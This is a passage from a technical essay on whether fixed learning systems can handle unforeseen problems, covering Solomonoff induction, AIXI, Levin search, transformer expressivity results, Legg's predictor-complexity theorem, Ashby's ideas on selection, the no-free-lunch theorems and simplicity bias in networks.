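Here $U$ is a universal machine and $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. A 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. No program is the beginning of another, so their total weight cannot exceed 1. The rule assigns probability $M(x1)/M(x)$ to the next bit being 1.

Suppose a 100-bit program generates the whole sequence. That program contributes $2^{-100}$ to $M(x)$ however long the sequence becomes, so $M(x)$ is always at least $2^{-100}$. The product of the probabilities that the rule gave to the actual bits is at least $M(x)$. This product at least halves each time the rule gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 100 times, even if the sequence never ends.

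Nobody had to foresee the pattern or even its kind. The designer does choose $U$, but choosing a different machine lengthens or shortens programs by at most the length of a program that translates between the two. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) therefore counts Solomonoff's result as evidence that a learner can be fully general.

No computer can carry out the rule exactly, because that would require determining which programs will eventually print $x$, and no program can do that in every case. A second program can also defeat any predictor that a computer can run, by running the predictor and always printing the opposite of its prediction. The output follows a definite rule, but the predictor gets every bit wrong. This works on a predictor that rewrites itself too, since that is also a program. Shane Legg later proved that a computable predictor can learn to predict all sequences up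 to some level of complexity only if the predictor itself is about that complex.

A computer can still approximate the rule. One fixed program can run all programs up to a certain length for a certain number of steps, add up the weights of those that have printed $x$, and then repeat this with longer programs and more steps. Its estimate of $M(x)$ never falls and converges on the true value, although nobody can tell how close it is at any point. Hall argues that because the approximations can keep getting better, no theorem limits learning machines to a fixed level. He is right, but time could still limit them, because the approximation might take longer than the age of the universe to reach anything useful.

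### From prediction to action

Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's rule to an agent that acts, which he called AIXI. At each step $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. It chooses

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)} ,$$

where $m$ is the last step it plans for. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum covers every program $q$ that could be the world, meaning that it would have produced all the agent's past observations and rewards in reply to its past actions, and would go on to produce some imagined future. Short programs again get more weight. AIXI multiplies each imagined future's weight by the total reward in it. Then it works backwards from step $m$, averaging over what the world might do and picking its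 own best action at each point, until it reaches the action to take now.

Laurent Orseau, who has researched agents like AIXI, calls it a tour de force in MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. He thinks it combines planning, generalization, curiosity and much else in one definition, and it starts with no knowledge of the task. Like Solomonoff's predictor, AIXI is incomputable, but Orseau considers approximating it a plausible route to general intelligence if researchers find several new ideas for doing so efficiently.

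He also points out that the formula puts the agent outside its world. The world can send AIXI observations but cannot change its program, whereas a real agent is software that other things can damage or edit. With Mark Ring, he studied agents whose memory the environment can read and overwrite. They found that a deterministic way of choosing actions cannot always be optimal in that setting, although AIXI's is both deterministic and optimal in the usual one. A real learner's program therefore stays fixed only if nothing in the world changes it, which proofs about AIXI assume.

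### Levin search and its price

Leonid Levin's universal search, published in 1973, is something a computer can actually run. It applies to any problem whose answers are easy to check, such as finding a proof or a route through a maze. It works as follows:

1. Set $i=1$.
2. Run every program $p$ of at most $i$ bits for $2^{\,i-\ell(p)}$ steps.
3. Check whatever each program has printed. If an answer is correct, stop.
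4. Otherwise, add 1 to $i$ and return to step 2.

Shorter programs get more time. When $i=30$, a 10-bit program runs for about a million steps, a 20-bit program for 1,024 and a 30-bit program for one. With the same kind of code as before, a round takes at most $2^i$ steps, and all the earlier rounds together take no more than the latest one. If a program of length $\ell$ needs $t$ steps to print and check the answer, the search finds the answer once $2^{\,i-\ell}$ reaches $t$, after roughly $2^{\ell}t$ steps in total.

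The search finds a 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps in round 30, after about $10^9$ steps, which take an ordinary computer a few seconds. A 100-bit program is still short, about as long as a dozen characters of text, but if it also runs for 1,000 steps, the search doesn't find it until round 110, after about $10^{33}$ steps. A machine that carried out a billion billion steps a second would need more than 30 million years to get that far.

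Levin search is nevertheless as fast as the best possible program for the problem, up to a constant factor of $2^{\ell}$, which does not grow with the size of the problem. But the factor can be too large for practical use, as when it is $2^{100}$. Orseau told MIRI that Levin search is not really practical, and he expects the Gödel machine, which must also find a proof before it changes itself, to be even slower.

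The same arithmetic suggests how a fixed learner could do much better. If the programming language had a built-in command that cut the 100-bit program to 20 bits, the search would fall from $10^{33}$ steps to $10^9$. Designers can supply such commands, but then the system's ability comes partly from the designers. Alternatively, the search program can give high probability to pieces of code that solved earlier problems, so that it finds programs containing them sooner. Orseau proposes something like this for OOPS, Jürgen Schmidhuber's descendant of Levin search, which Orseau thinks could be extended with a proper probability distribution over programs. The probabilities would be stored values, and the procedure that updates them would never have to change.

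### Why some researchers want the fixed part to be simple

Orseau and Thórisson both distrust large systems of hand-written modules. Orseau told MIRI that he could not see how anyone could be confident that such a "cognitive architecture" would keep working by itself for several decades. Thórisson wants systems that construct themselves, while Orseau prefers a simple, general learner with a proof of convergence, meaning that its predictions or choices approach the best possible ones as it gains experience.

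This is a good reason when designers cannot list the problems in advance. They can test a collection of modules only on problems they think of, whereas the limit of 100 mistakes in the example above covers every sequence that a 100-bit program can generate. However, a proof holds only under its assumptions. In 2011, for example, Orseau proved convergence for an agent that seeks knowledge instead of reward, but only in worlds without randomness. With randomness, the agent may mistake noise for information and keep watching a detuned television forever. He later worked with Hutter and Tor Lattimore on a version for random worlds that avoids this problem.

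Convergence also guarantees good performance only in the long run. A learner that converges may still perform poorly in the time available, as Levin search usually does.

### What a transformer can compute

The networks that companies train are much faster than Levin search but have fewer guarantees. Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer of the network updates a list of numbers for every token, using an operation called attention to draw on other tokens. The number of layers, or depth, is fixed, so a transformer that has to answer immediately performs no more successive operations on a long question than on a short one, although it performs more operations in parallel.

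Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, explain that in one pass a transformer can solve only problems in a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems with a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input's length. The class probably excludes tracking a simple machine through a long series of changes and finding out whether a route exists between two places when all the streets are one-way. The limit to $\mathsf{TC}^0$ holds for every setting of the weights, so training cannot remove it. The exclusion of these two problems, however, depends on unproved conjectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that nobody has shown $\mathsf{TC}^0$ to be smaller than $\mathsf{P}$, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

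A transformer can escape the limit by writing out intermediate steps, known as a "chain of thought", because it reads the tokens it has already written before producing the next one. To imitate a Turing machine, it writes one token for each of the machine's steps, recording the new state, the symbol written and the direction the reading head moved. It does not need to store the tape, because it can work out which symbol the head is on from these tokens. It adds up the past movements to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads off the symbol written then.

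For an input of length $n$ and $t(n)$ written steps, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))\subseteq\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))\subseteq\widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}\big(t(n)^2+n^2\big).$$

The middle term is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many steps. The outer terms are the sets of problems that a Turing machine can solve in the times shown, with the tilde meaning that logarithmic factors are ignored. If the number of steps can grow as any power of $n$, transformers can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{P}$. A number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of $n$ hardly helps. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), it leaves the transformer inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, whereas letting the depth grow at that rate is enough to solve the one-way streets problem.

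These proofs idealize the network. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of its numbers grow with the length of the text, and they use "hard" attention, which selects the best-matching tokens, where real models use a smooth weighting called softmax. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proved that softmax transformers can also imitate any Turing machine. Brösamle and Eckstein say this imitation takes exponentially many steps. They avoid the slowdown by letting the network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. In their construction, a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for texts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens.

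Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, went furthest towards a network that never grows. Their transformer has a fixed number of weights of fixed precision, and only its context window, the stretch of text it can see at once, gets longer. The network uses the window as a queue, reading the oldest token and adding a new one at the end. With a window of a given length, such networks can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with that much memory. One such network could compute anything computable if its prompt contained the right program. Li and Wang point out that the network could also find the program itself by running Levin search, so the prompt would not have to contain it.

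### Is it still one fixed system?

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that most of these results are not about a single system. If the window or the precision has to grow with the input, the theorem describes a family of networks, one for each input length. A model in actual use has a fixed window, so what it can compute depends mainly on the ordinary software that decides which text to put in the window. If this software replaces older text with a summary whenever the window fills up, the whole system is no more powerful than a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. It cannot check whether an arbitrarily long string is a palindrome. If the software instead slides the window along the text, adding each new token at the end and deleting one from the front, the same model can do whatever a Turing machine can do with memory proportional to the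 input.

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no single finite-precision transformer can do arithmetic correctly on expressions of every length, even if it writes out its steps. The proof assumes softmax attention and a common way of encoding token positions. At finite precision this encoding eventually repeats, so the network can't tell some positions apart. Unlimited precision would not fully solve the problem, because softmax spreads attention over all the tokens. Changing one digit early in a text of $n$ tokens changes the output of an $L$-layer network by at most about $(\ln n)^{L-1}/n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows, even though one digit can change the correct answer completely. This does not contradict Li and Wang, who use hard attention and adjust the position encoding when they lengthen the window.

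| System | What grows with the problem | What it can compute | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth, answers in one pass | precision | only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
| Polynomially many written steps | precision, window | exactly the problems in $\mathsf{P}$ | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Constant-size network, unlimited steps | window | whatever fits in memory the size of the window | Li and Wang |
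| Fixed window, older text summarized | nothing | at most what a finite automaton can | Cui and colleagues |
| Fixed window sliding over stored text | stored text | whatever fits in memory proportional to the input | Cui and colleagues |
| Fixed window with finite precision, plus memory and tools | external memory | anything computable | Qiao and colleagues |

The negative results are weaker evidence against general fixed learners than they appear. A laptop has finite memory, so it is strictly a finite automaton, yet it can run new programs. Like the laptop, a frozen model becomes computationally universal when it is given external memory. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) demonstrated this with an existing model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, without changing its weights. Schuurmans connected the model to a simple read-write memory and wrote a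 prompt for each of the 15 states of a small universal Turing machine. The model had to give the correct output for only a finite set of prompts, so he could check them all.

Later work did not need the separate memory. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used a system that repeatedly reads the start of a string, adds one or two symbols to the end and deletes one from the front. This system is universal with 2,027 rules, and they found a single prompt that made Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 apply every rule correctly.

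These demonstrations counter part of the constructivist's argument. A system with a fixed network can still use new methods of doing a task, because it can receive them as text, though in Schuurmans's experiment a person wrote that text.

### Universality without learning

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, show how little universality proves about intelligence. They got a trained model, Llama 4, to apply all 1,857 rules of a smaller universal system, then tried the same with untrained networks whose weights were random. The random networks needed a special code for the symbols, which the researchers found by training two other networks to translate into and out of it. Above a certain size, several kinds of random network could also apply all the rules. The researchers conclude that training makes a language model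 programmable in ordinary language but does not give it its computational power.

A universal network with random weights is useless for almost any purpose, so universality cannot be what makes a system good at unforeseen problems. Cui and colleagues note that proving a network can compute something does not show that it could learn to do so, or that it would use the solution reliably. The proofs rely on weights chosen by hand, but training has to find weights from examples, and gradient descent may find quite different ones.

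Brösamle and Eckstein tested how well their theory predicts what networks learn. They trained small transformers to imitate a standard search method on Sudoku puzzles. Networks that periodically summarized their work, and so kept the text short, reliably solved very hard puzzles. Networks of the same size that wrote everything out failed once the text passed a certain length. A bigger network helped, as the theory suggests it should, while raising the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. But Brösamle and Eckstein acknowledge that transformers are hard to train on finite automata, which their theory says transformers can represent. So the theory is much better at identifying what a network will never learn than at predicting what it will learn.

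### Hall's threshold

Hall asks whether learning has a threshold, comparable to universality in computation, above which a program could improve itself without limit. Sceptics call belief in such a program the "bootstrap fallacy". Their main evidence is half a century of learning programs that began well and then stalled. Hall says the programs that learned from experience could not learn outside a predefined area, and the general ones "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Some of the best-known failures, such as Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, were attempts at self-improvement, so this record is at least as much a problem for constructivists as for people who favour fixed learners.

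Sceptics also cite animals. Chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build a chimpanzee-level AI, and humans too learn in set phases and then level off. Sceptics further argue that fast learning needs a strong inductive bias, a built-in preference for some hypotheses over others. A strong bias makes a learner narrow, so any learner quick enough to be useful must be limited. They find further support in the no-free-lunch theorems, by which no learner beats another on average over all possible problems.

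Hall replies that the failures all involve brains and programs below the threshold. That may be true, but the same reply would excuse any number of further failures. His arguments from evolution and science are better. Evolution is also a search, but it continued past single-celled life instead of stalling as Lenat's programs did. He finds the example of the scientific community most compelling. Individual scientists forget things, get set in their ways and die, but the community can try many different biases until one fits, and he sees no upper limit to what it can learn. Anyone who could build one machine with human-level intelligence could build a community of them, so he concludes that universal learning is possible.

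He thought the average person might fall just short of the threshold, and that machines would have to match research scientists and work as a community before they could improve themselves without limit. He therefore expected any takeoff to be slow. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", since automatic programming was then among the least developed parts of the field. That last prediction now looks wrong, because programming is one of the things language models do best.

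Hall is extrapolating from experience, as the sceptics do, and a few centuries of scientific progress cannot show that there is no upper limit. But a fixed learner could be general without being unlimited. Quantum mechanics and the theory of computation are good examples of what Chollet calls extreme generalization. The brain's inherited design has hardly changed over those centuries, while people's knowledge, books and instruments have changed enormously. A constructivist can reply that brains rewire themselves as they learn, and that science has also revised its methods, for instance by adopting controlled experiments. Whether a method learned from a book counts as self-modification depends on where one draws the system's boundary, as it does for a frozen model that can use notes.

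## Where ability beyond the designer's can come from

In 1952 the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. He argued that a designer who specifies every detail of such a machine limits it to his own ideas. He proposed that the machine instead vary its play at random and keep whatever gets good results. Julian Bigelow, an engineer who had helped build one of the first electronic computers, replied that randomness adds no information.

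Both had a point, because Ashby's recipe combines variation, selection and feedback, which contribute different things. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 opening plans beats a certain opponent, and nobody knows which. Variation supplies the plans. A random generator will eventually produce the winning plan, and so will a program that lists the plans alphabetically, but neither method identifies it. Selection is the rule "keep a plan that wins", which a designer can write without knowing any good plans. Feedback is the result of each game, and it is the only source of information about which plan to keep. If the machine tries one plan per game, it needs about 512 games on average. If it could get the answer to any yes-or-no question about the winning plan, ten answers would be enough, because each can halve the number of plans left.

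So Bigelow was right about the random source, but the machine as a whole does gain information from its results, and its environment in effect helps design it. Ashby's 1952 article on the chess player relies on this gain. According to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, the editor's introduction to a group of Ashby's papers, Ashby showed that a machine able to use its experience can eventually exhibit more "design" than its designer put in.

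Ability beyond the designer's can come from information that the designer never had, or from consequences that the designer could not work out. The second source is enough for chess, as AlphaZero shows. Its designers already knew the rules of the game, and anyone with its program and a record of its random numbers could recompute every weight, so in Bigelow's sense it gained nothing from outside. Its strength illustrates Turing's point that working out consequences can produce something new. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen also needs the first source, because it cannot work out where the coffee is by computation alone.

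### Intelligence as selection

Ashby took the argument beyond chess in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956). Producing answers is easy, he says, because any random process will produce all of them eventually. The equation $\cos^2x+\sin^2x=1$ has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 signs, there are about $2^{73}$ strings of that length. Ashby calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, with their left and right turns read as a binary code, spell out the equation more than 100,000 times a second. A child who doodles the equation is not yet a mathematician, because he will just as readily write that the sum is 2. As he learns mathematics, he writes fewer equations, and a larger share of them are right. Ashby concludes that people wrongly admire geniuses for producing new ideas, which is easy, when their skill lies in rejecting the bad ones.

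Ashby then considers the objection that a device can select only what its designer made it to select. He thinks a designer can make a small selection that sets off a larger one. Someone who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to telephone Green has made a one-bit choice. His secretary then picks out Green's number from 50,000 others, a selection of 15.6 bits. Similarly, a stoker can drive a whole factory by shovelling coal, because his small effort releases the much larger energy of the fuel. Ashby suggests that medieval engineers must have used the same reasoning as the objection to conclude that no machine could give out more work than a man put in.

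The secretary in the example can find the number only because she has a directory, just as the stoker can run the factory only because he has coal. Selection can exceed what the designer put in, but the rest has to come from another source.

Ashby had built a machine on this principle, the Homeostat. It has four boxes that act on one another, each with a needle. Whenever the needles are not stable at their central positions, the machine changes the conditions inside the boxes until the needles settle there. Ashby gave it about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers without knowing which would work, and a bystander could start it in any condition. Ashby therefore did not foresee the solutions, but he chose the goal. The same is true of a machine he only imagined, which would search for a way of organizing society with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent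 crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family.

Such a search could take impossibly long. A thousand settings with a hundred possible values each have $100^{1000}$ combinations, too many for a machine of any speed to try. But if the machine can test each setting separately, it needs only 100,000 trials, which take little more than a day at one per second. Ashby hoped that real problems would be closer to this second case. He said that in nature many parts of a system are independent and small changes usually have small effects, and that past experience shows where not to look. He considered chess a misleading test of a mechanical brain because moving a rook by one square can abruptly change the value of a position.

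These hopes are assumptions about the world, and a machine that relies on them will search badly wherever they are false. Could a learner with unlimited time do without them?

### A sequence to defeat every predictor

It could not. Legg (2006) shows this in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* for one of the simplest kinds of learning, guessing the next bit of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. His predictor is a program that reads the bits so far and always returns a guess. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, and it may use as much time and memory as it likes. The complexity $K(\omega)$ of a sequence $\omega$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and the complexity $K(p)$ of a predictor $p$ is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses.

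As before, a program defeats the predictor by running it and printing the opposite of each guess:

$$x_{n+1}=1-p(x_1x_2\ldots x_n).$$

A predictor that guesses 0 first and then repeats the last bit will get every bit of 101010... wrong, though the pattern is simple. It guesses 0 when the first bit is 1, then guesses 1 when the second bit is 0, and so on. One could change the predictor to expect alternation, or give it both rules and have it use the one that has been more accurate so far. But for each new version, choosing every bit to be the opposite of its guess produces a sequence that it always gets wrong.

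| Predictor | Sequence on which every guess is wrong |
|---|---|
| Says 0 first, then repeats the last bit | 101010101... |
| Says 0 first, then the opposite of the last bit | 111111111... |
| Follows whichever of these two has made fewer mistakes, and the first one if they are level | 100110011... |

The sequence that a predictor always guesses wrong is never much more complex than the predictor. A program can print it by running the predictor and flipping each guess, which takes only a few extra instructions. Those instructions take $c$ bits, where $c$ is the same for every predictor, so $K(\omega)\le K(p)+c$.

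Letting the learner guess at random, with probabilities, does not remove the limit, which is another way in which Bigelow was right. A program can estimate which bit the predictor gives a lower probability and print that one, so the predictor will do no better than a coin toss.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar construction in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic, which Putnam took to be a search for a universal method of learning from experience. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes the result as a conflict between two plausible demands on a universal method, that it should eventually pick up every computable pattern and that it should be computable itself. Solomonoff's predictor meets the first demand but is not computable.

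### How much a predictor must contain

Legg uses the same construction to prove that a predictor can learn all sequences up to some complexity only if it is about that complex itself. Suppose that $p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. The sequence $\omega$ that defeats $p$ cannot be one of these, so its complexity is greater than $n$. But its complexity is at most $c$ bits more than that of $p$. Therefore

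$$n<K(\omega)\le K(p)+c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad K(p)>n-c .$$

A predictor of nearly this minimum size exists. Its designer needs to know $h$, the number of programs of up to $n$ bits that print endless sequences. The predictor runs all programs of up to $n$ bits side by side until $h$ of them have printed enough bits. It ignores any whose output disagrees with the sequence so far and uses one of the rest to predict the next bit. Only finitely many sequences are possible, so the predictor eventually rules out the wrong ones. Writing down $h$ takes about $n$ bits, which accounts for nearly all of the predictor's length. No single program can compute $h$ for every $n$, because a short predictor could then contain that program instead of $h$ and contradict the theorem. The predictor also cannot learn $h$ from the sequence.

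The theorem concerns predictors that learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, so it doesn't show that a system can't learn sequences more complex than its design. Legg points out that a simple predictor can learn some sequences that are far more complex than itself. His proof uses a predictor that always predicts 0, which learns any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however long and irregular the beginning is.

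Repeating blocks are a better example because the predictor has to discover the block. At each step it finds the shortest block whose repetition fits all the bits so far, and uses it to guess the next bit. Suppose the sequence repeats a block of a million random bits. Each mistake rules out a block length, so the predictor makes at most a million mistakes, however long the sequence runs. Its program is only a few lines long and its designer need never have seen the block, but the predictor eventually can reproduce all million bits.

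The sequences that no simple predictor can learn are also very unusual. Legg proves that one small fixed predictor learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, prints the $n$th bit within $2^n$ steps. Any program that prints a sequence this predictor cannot learn must exceed that limit infinitely often, and at the hundredth bit the limit is already more than $10^{30}$ steps. Nobody will ever meet such a sequence in practice and have the computing power to check it.

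That helps less in practice, because Legg's small predictor is also far too slow to use. He notes a similar result for predictors with limited time. A predictor that must answer within a second fails on some sequence that takes little more than a second per bit to produce. Practical limits are therefore much tighter than the theorem about complexity suggests, but they come from speed and memory and have little to do with what the designer foresaw. The designer could foresee the failure exactly by running the predictor and flipping its guesses.

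### Can a predictor edit its way out?

A predictor cannot avoid this failure by rewriting itself when it detects its mistakes, as constructivists might hope. If the predictor that repeats the last bit rewrites itself after three mistakes in a row to predict alternation, it predicts 101010... correctly from the fourth bit onwards. But it gets every bit of 10111111... wrong, because the first three bits trigger the change and the new rule is wrong about all the others. After a further rewrite, there would still be a sequence that it always gets wrong.

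Legg states no theorem about self-editing predictors, but one follows from his definition of a predictor, which requires only a program that returns a guess for every finite string of bits. By the interpreter argument, a self-editing program and its interpreter together form one fixed program. This combined program guesses from the bits so far alone, so it is a predictor in Legg's sense, and it is longer than the self-editing program's original text only by the length of the interpreter. There is therefore a sequence about as simple as the original text that the self-editing predictor will never learn, however elaborate its later versions become. If an edit makes the program run forever without giving a guess, it no longer meets the definition, but it doesn't learn the sequence either.

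The inference applies only if the predictor receives nothing except the sequence. With access to a library or a helpful engineer, it might obtain information that the sequence does not contain, such as the number $h$. But a fixed predictor could store the same information as data. Self-editing can still make a learner faster, which $K$ does not measure, but it does not extend the range of patterns that the learner can pick up from the same evidence.

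### The no-free-lunch theorems

Legg's theorem does not show how often a learner fails. The no-free-lunch theorems, which Hall's sceptics cite, suggest that every learner fails equally often. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved them in the 1990s.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the theorems with a bowl of oatmeal. Each morning for three days, somebody guesses whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on the previous days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of guessing. The table gives the number of wrong guesses for three of these methods. The second and third methods guess "tasty" on the first morning, when there is no previous day to base a guess on.

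| What happens | Always guess tasty | Expect the same as yesterday | Expect the opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Every column contains one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3, as do the columns for the other 125 methods. Each method gets half its guesses wrong, averaged over the eight histories. Wolpert and Schaffer proved the equivalent for classification, where a learner sees labelled examples and has to label new ones. Every learner gets half of the new examples right, averaged over all possible ways of labelling them. Wolpert concluded that no learning method has more formal justification than another. The common method of cross-validation tests several learners on data held back from training and picks the best, but on his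 view picking the worst would be equally justified.

The average gives every history the same weight. If all eight histories are equally likely, each breakfast is a fair coin toss, and past breakfasts contain no information about the next. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, which is why no method learns. Wolpert's defence was that anyone who favours another weighting has to justify it. They reply that equal weighting also needs a justification, which Wolpert never gave.

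They accept a weaker claim, which doesn't rely on an average, that every learning algorithm that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Legg's construction is an example, since a program written to print 101010... predicts that sequence perfectly. Every such learner therefore has an inductive bias, including one that rewrites itself, because it also turns data into conclusions by a rule.

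Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think this discredits standard methods, because many of them take a model as well as data. A model here is a set of hypotheses or a prior that the user chooses for the problem at hand. One can prove that such a method does well relative to its model without assuming anything about the universe as a whole. This is a sensible defence, but it doesn't show that the methods can handle unforeseen problems on their own, because a person who has to choose a suitable model for each new kind of problem is still anticipating the problem. To learn without that help, a learner needs one bias that suits many kinds of problem.

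### A preference for simplicity

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that a preference for simple patterns is such a bias. If the theorems' average described the world, almost all data sets would be incompressible noise, because short programs are scarce. Fewer than one string of bits in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself. The researchers showed that real data sets are compressible by using trained networks to compress the labels of image collections and of ordinary tables of data. On most of the tables, the compressed labels took up much less space than the originals, even with the size of the network included.

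They then tested whether networks are biased towards simple patterns even outside the field they were designed for. In one experiment they took tables of data on subjects such as online clicks and airline delays and turned each row into a small picture, with one pixel per column. They trained a convolutional network on these pictures. Engineers designed such networks for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are usually related, but in these pictures the neighbours were unrelated. The network still did well. A mathematical bound based only on how far the researchers could compress the trained network accounted for most of its success on new rows.

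The researchers also measured the probability that the language model GPT-3 assigned to number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas, such as $(2+i)\times i$, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability fell roughly exponentially as the formulas got longer, which is close to how Solomonoff's rule weights programs. Networks of the GPT-2 design with random weights, which had not been trained on any text, also produced simple sequences far more often than complicated ones, so GPT-3's preference may not come entirely from the human text it was trained on.

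The convolutional network is the best evidence here, because it shows that a bias can be useful on problems its designers were not thinking about. The untrained networks are weaker evidence, because the patterns they favoured were mostly repetitions, and a tendency to repeat a symbol is very different from the ability to find an unfamiliar law. Public data sets also probably make the world look more orderly than it is, because people rarely collect and publish a table unless they expect something in it to be predictable. Goldblum and colleagues can reasonably answer that people want machines to solve the same sort of problem that they collect data about, but this gives less assurance about problems that nobody has thought of yet.

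A person usually also decides which learner to use, and Roitblat counts this choice among the human contributions to a model's success. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that a program could make the choice too, and that it would need surprisingly little data to choose among a vast number of models. If it tested 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples and kept the best, there is a 99% probability that the chosen model's error rate on further examples would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate in the test. The calculation assumes that the further examples come from the same source as the test examples, so it does not cover a change in the kind of problem.

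How simple a pattern is also depends on what has to represent it, so a pattern that a ten-line program can describe may still be hard for a particular network to find. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that the limit on a transformer's computation rules out some very short algorithms. On recursive problems, where the solution involves solving smaller versions of the same problem, transformers tend to learn shortcuts that fail on new cases.

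None of this proves that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) defends a preference for simplicity only relative to a chosen model, and holds that no model has an absolute justification. But to solve unforeseen problems, a fixed learner does not need a proof that holds in every possible world. Humans solve such problems without one. It is enough if the problems that arise have the kind of structure the learner favours, and experiments can test whether they do.

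### What the designer still decides

Designers cannot avoid giving a learner preferences, but a preference limits it much less than an outright exclusion. A result that Sterkenburg presents puts a number on the difference. Suppose a learner combines the forecasts of many predictors. The designer gives predictor $i$ a starting weight $w_i$, and the learner then adjusts the weights according to how well each predictor does. Score every forecast by $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the bit that actually came next, so that confident mistakes are expensive and a fifty-fifty guess costs 1. On any sequence, however long,

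$$\text{learner's total}\;\le\;\text{predictor }i\text{'s total}+\log_2\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

The learner's probability for the whole sequence is the weighted sum of the predictors' probabilities, so it is at least predictor $i$'s probability times its weight $w_i$.

Suppose the designer gave the right predictor a weight $w_i$ of one in a million. Then $\log_2(1/w_i)$ is about 20, so the low weight adds no more to the learner's total loss over the whole future than 20 blind guesses would. If the designer left that predictor out, $w_i$ is zero and the formula gives no guarantee. The learner may then never recover, however much data it sees. AERA writes its own models, but the templates in its executive can still exclude a pattern in this way.

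Designers can include a pattern without having thought of it. A program that lists every predictor up to a certain length will include vast numbers that nobody has considered, just as the program for repeating blocks covers every block. The constructivist is right that designers set a boundary, but it includes everything they left possible, which can be far more than they had in mind. Within that boundary, the designers' weights and the available computing power determine how soon the learner finds a pattern. The designers also decide what counts as a good result and what feedback the learner receives. Ashby's machine for reorganizing society might find an arrangement that no economist had imagined, but it could not learn to reduce the crime figures if nobody connected it to them.

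## How trained networks handle tasks nobody prepared them for

A network's architecture allows it to learn many things, and training determines which of them it learns. This is easiest to study in small transformers trained on artificial tasks, because researchers know exactly which tasks were in the training data. They rarely know this about a large language model. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) points out that the overlap between such a model's training data and a test is often hard to measure.

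Most of these experiments concern in-context learning, in which a network learns a task from examples in its input while its weights do not change. For instance, a researcher could give a language model five product names with their stock codes and ask for the code of a sixth. The model has to infer the coding rule from the five examples, and it retains nothing once they are removed from its input.

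### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, gave transformers tasks that each had a hidden rule. The rule is a list $w$ of eight numbers. An example consists of eight more numbers, $x$, and a result $y$. To get the result, one multiplies each number in $x$ by the matching number in $w$, adds up the products and adds some random noise $\varepsilon$:

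$$y=w^{\top}x+\varepsilon .$$

The network takes up to 16 examples that follow one rule and predicts each result from the examples before it. The researchers trained it on only $M$ different rules, though always with fresh examples. They varied $M$ and then tested the networks on rules not used in training.

A network could solve this problem in two ways. It could memorize the $M$ training rules and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

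$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\,w^{(i)}}{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}} .$$

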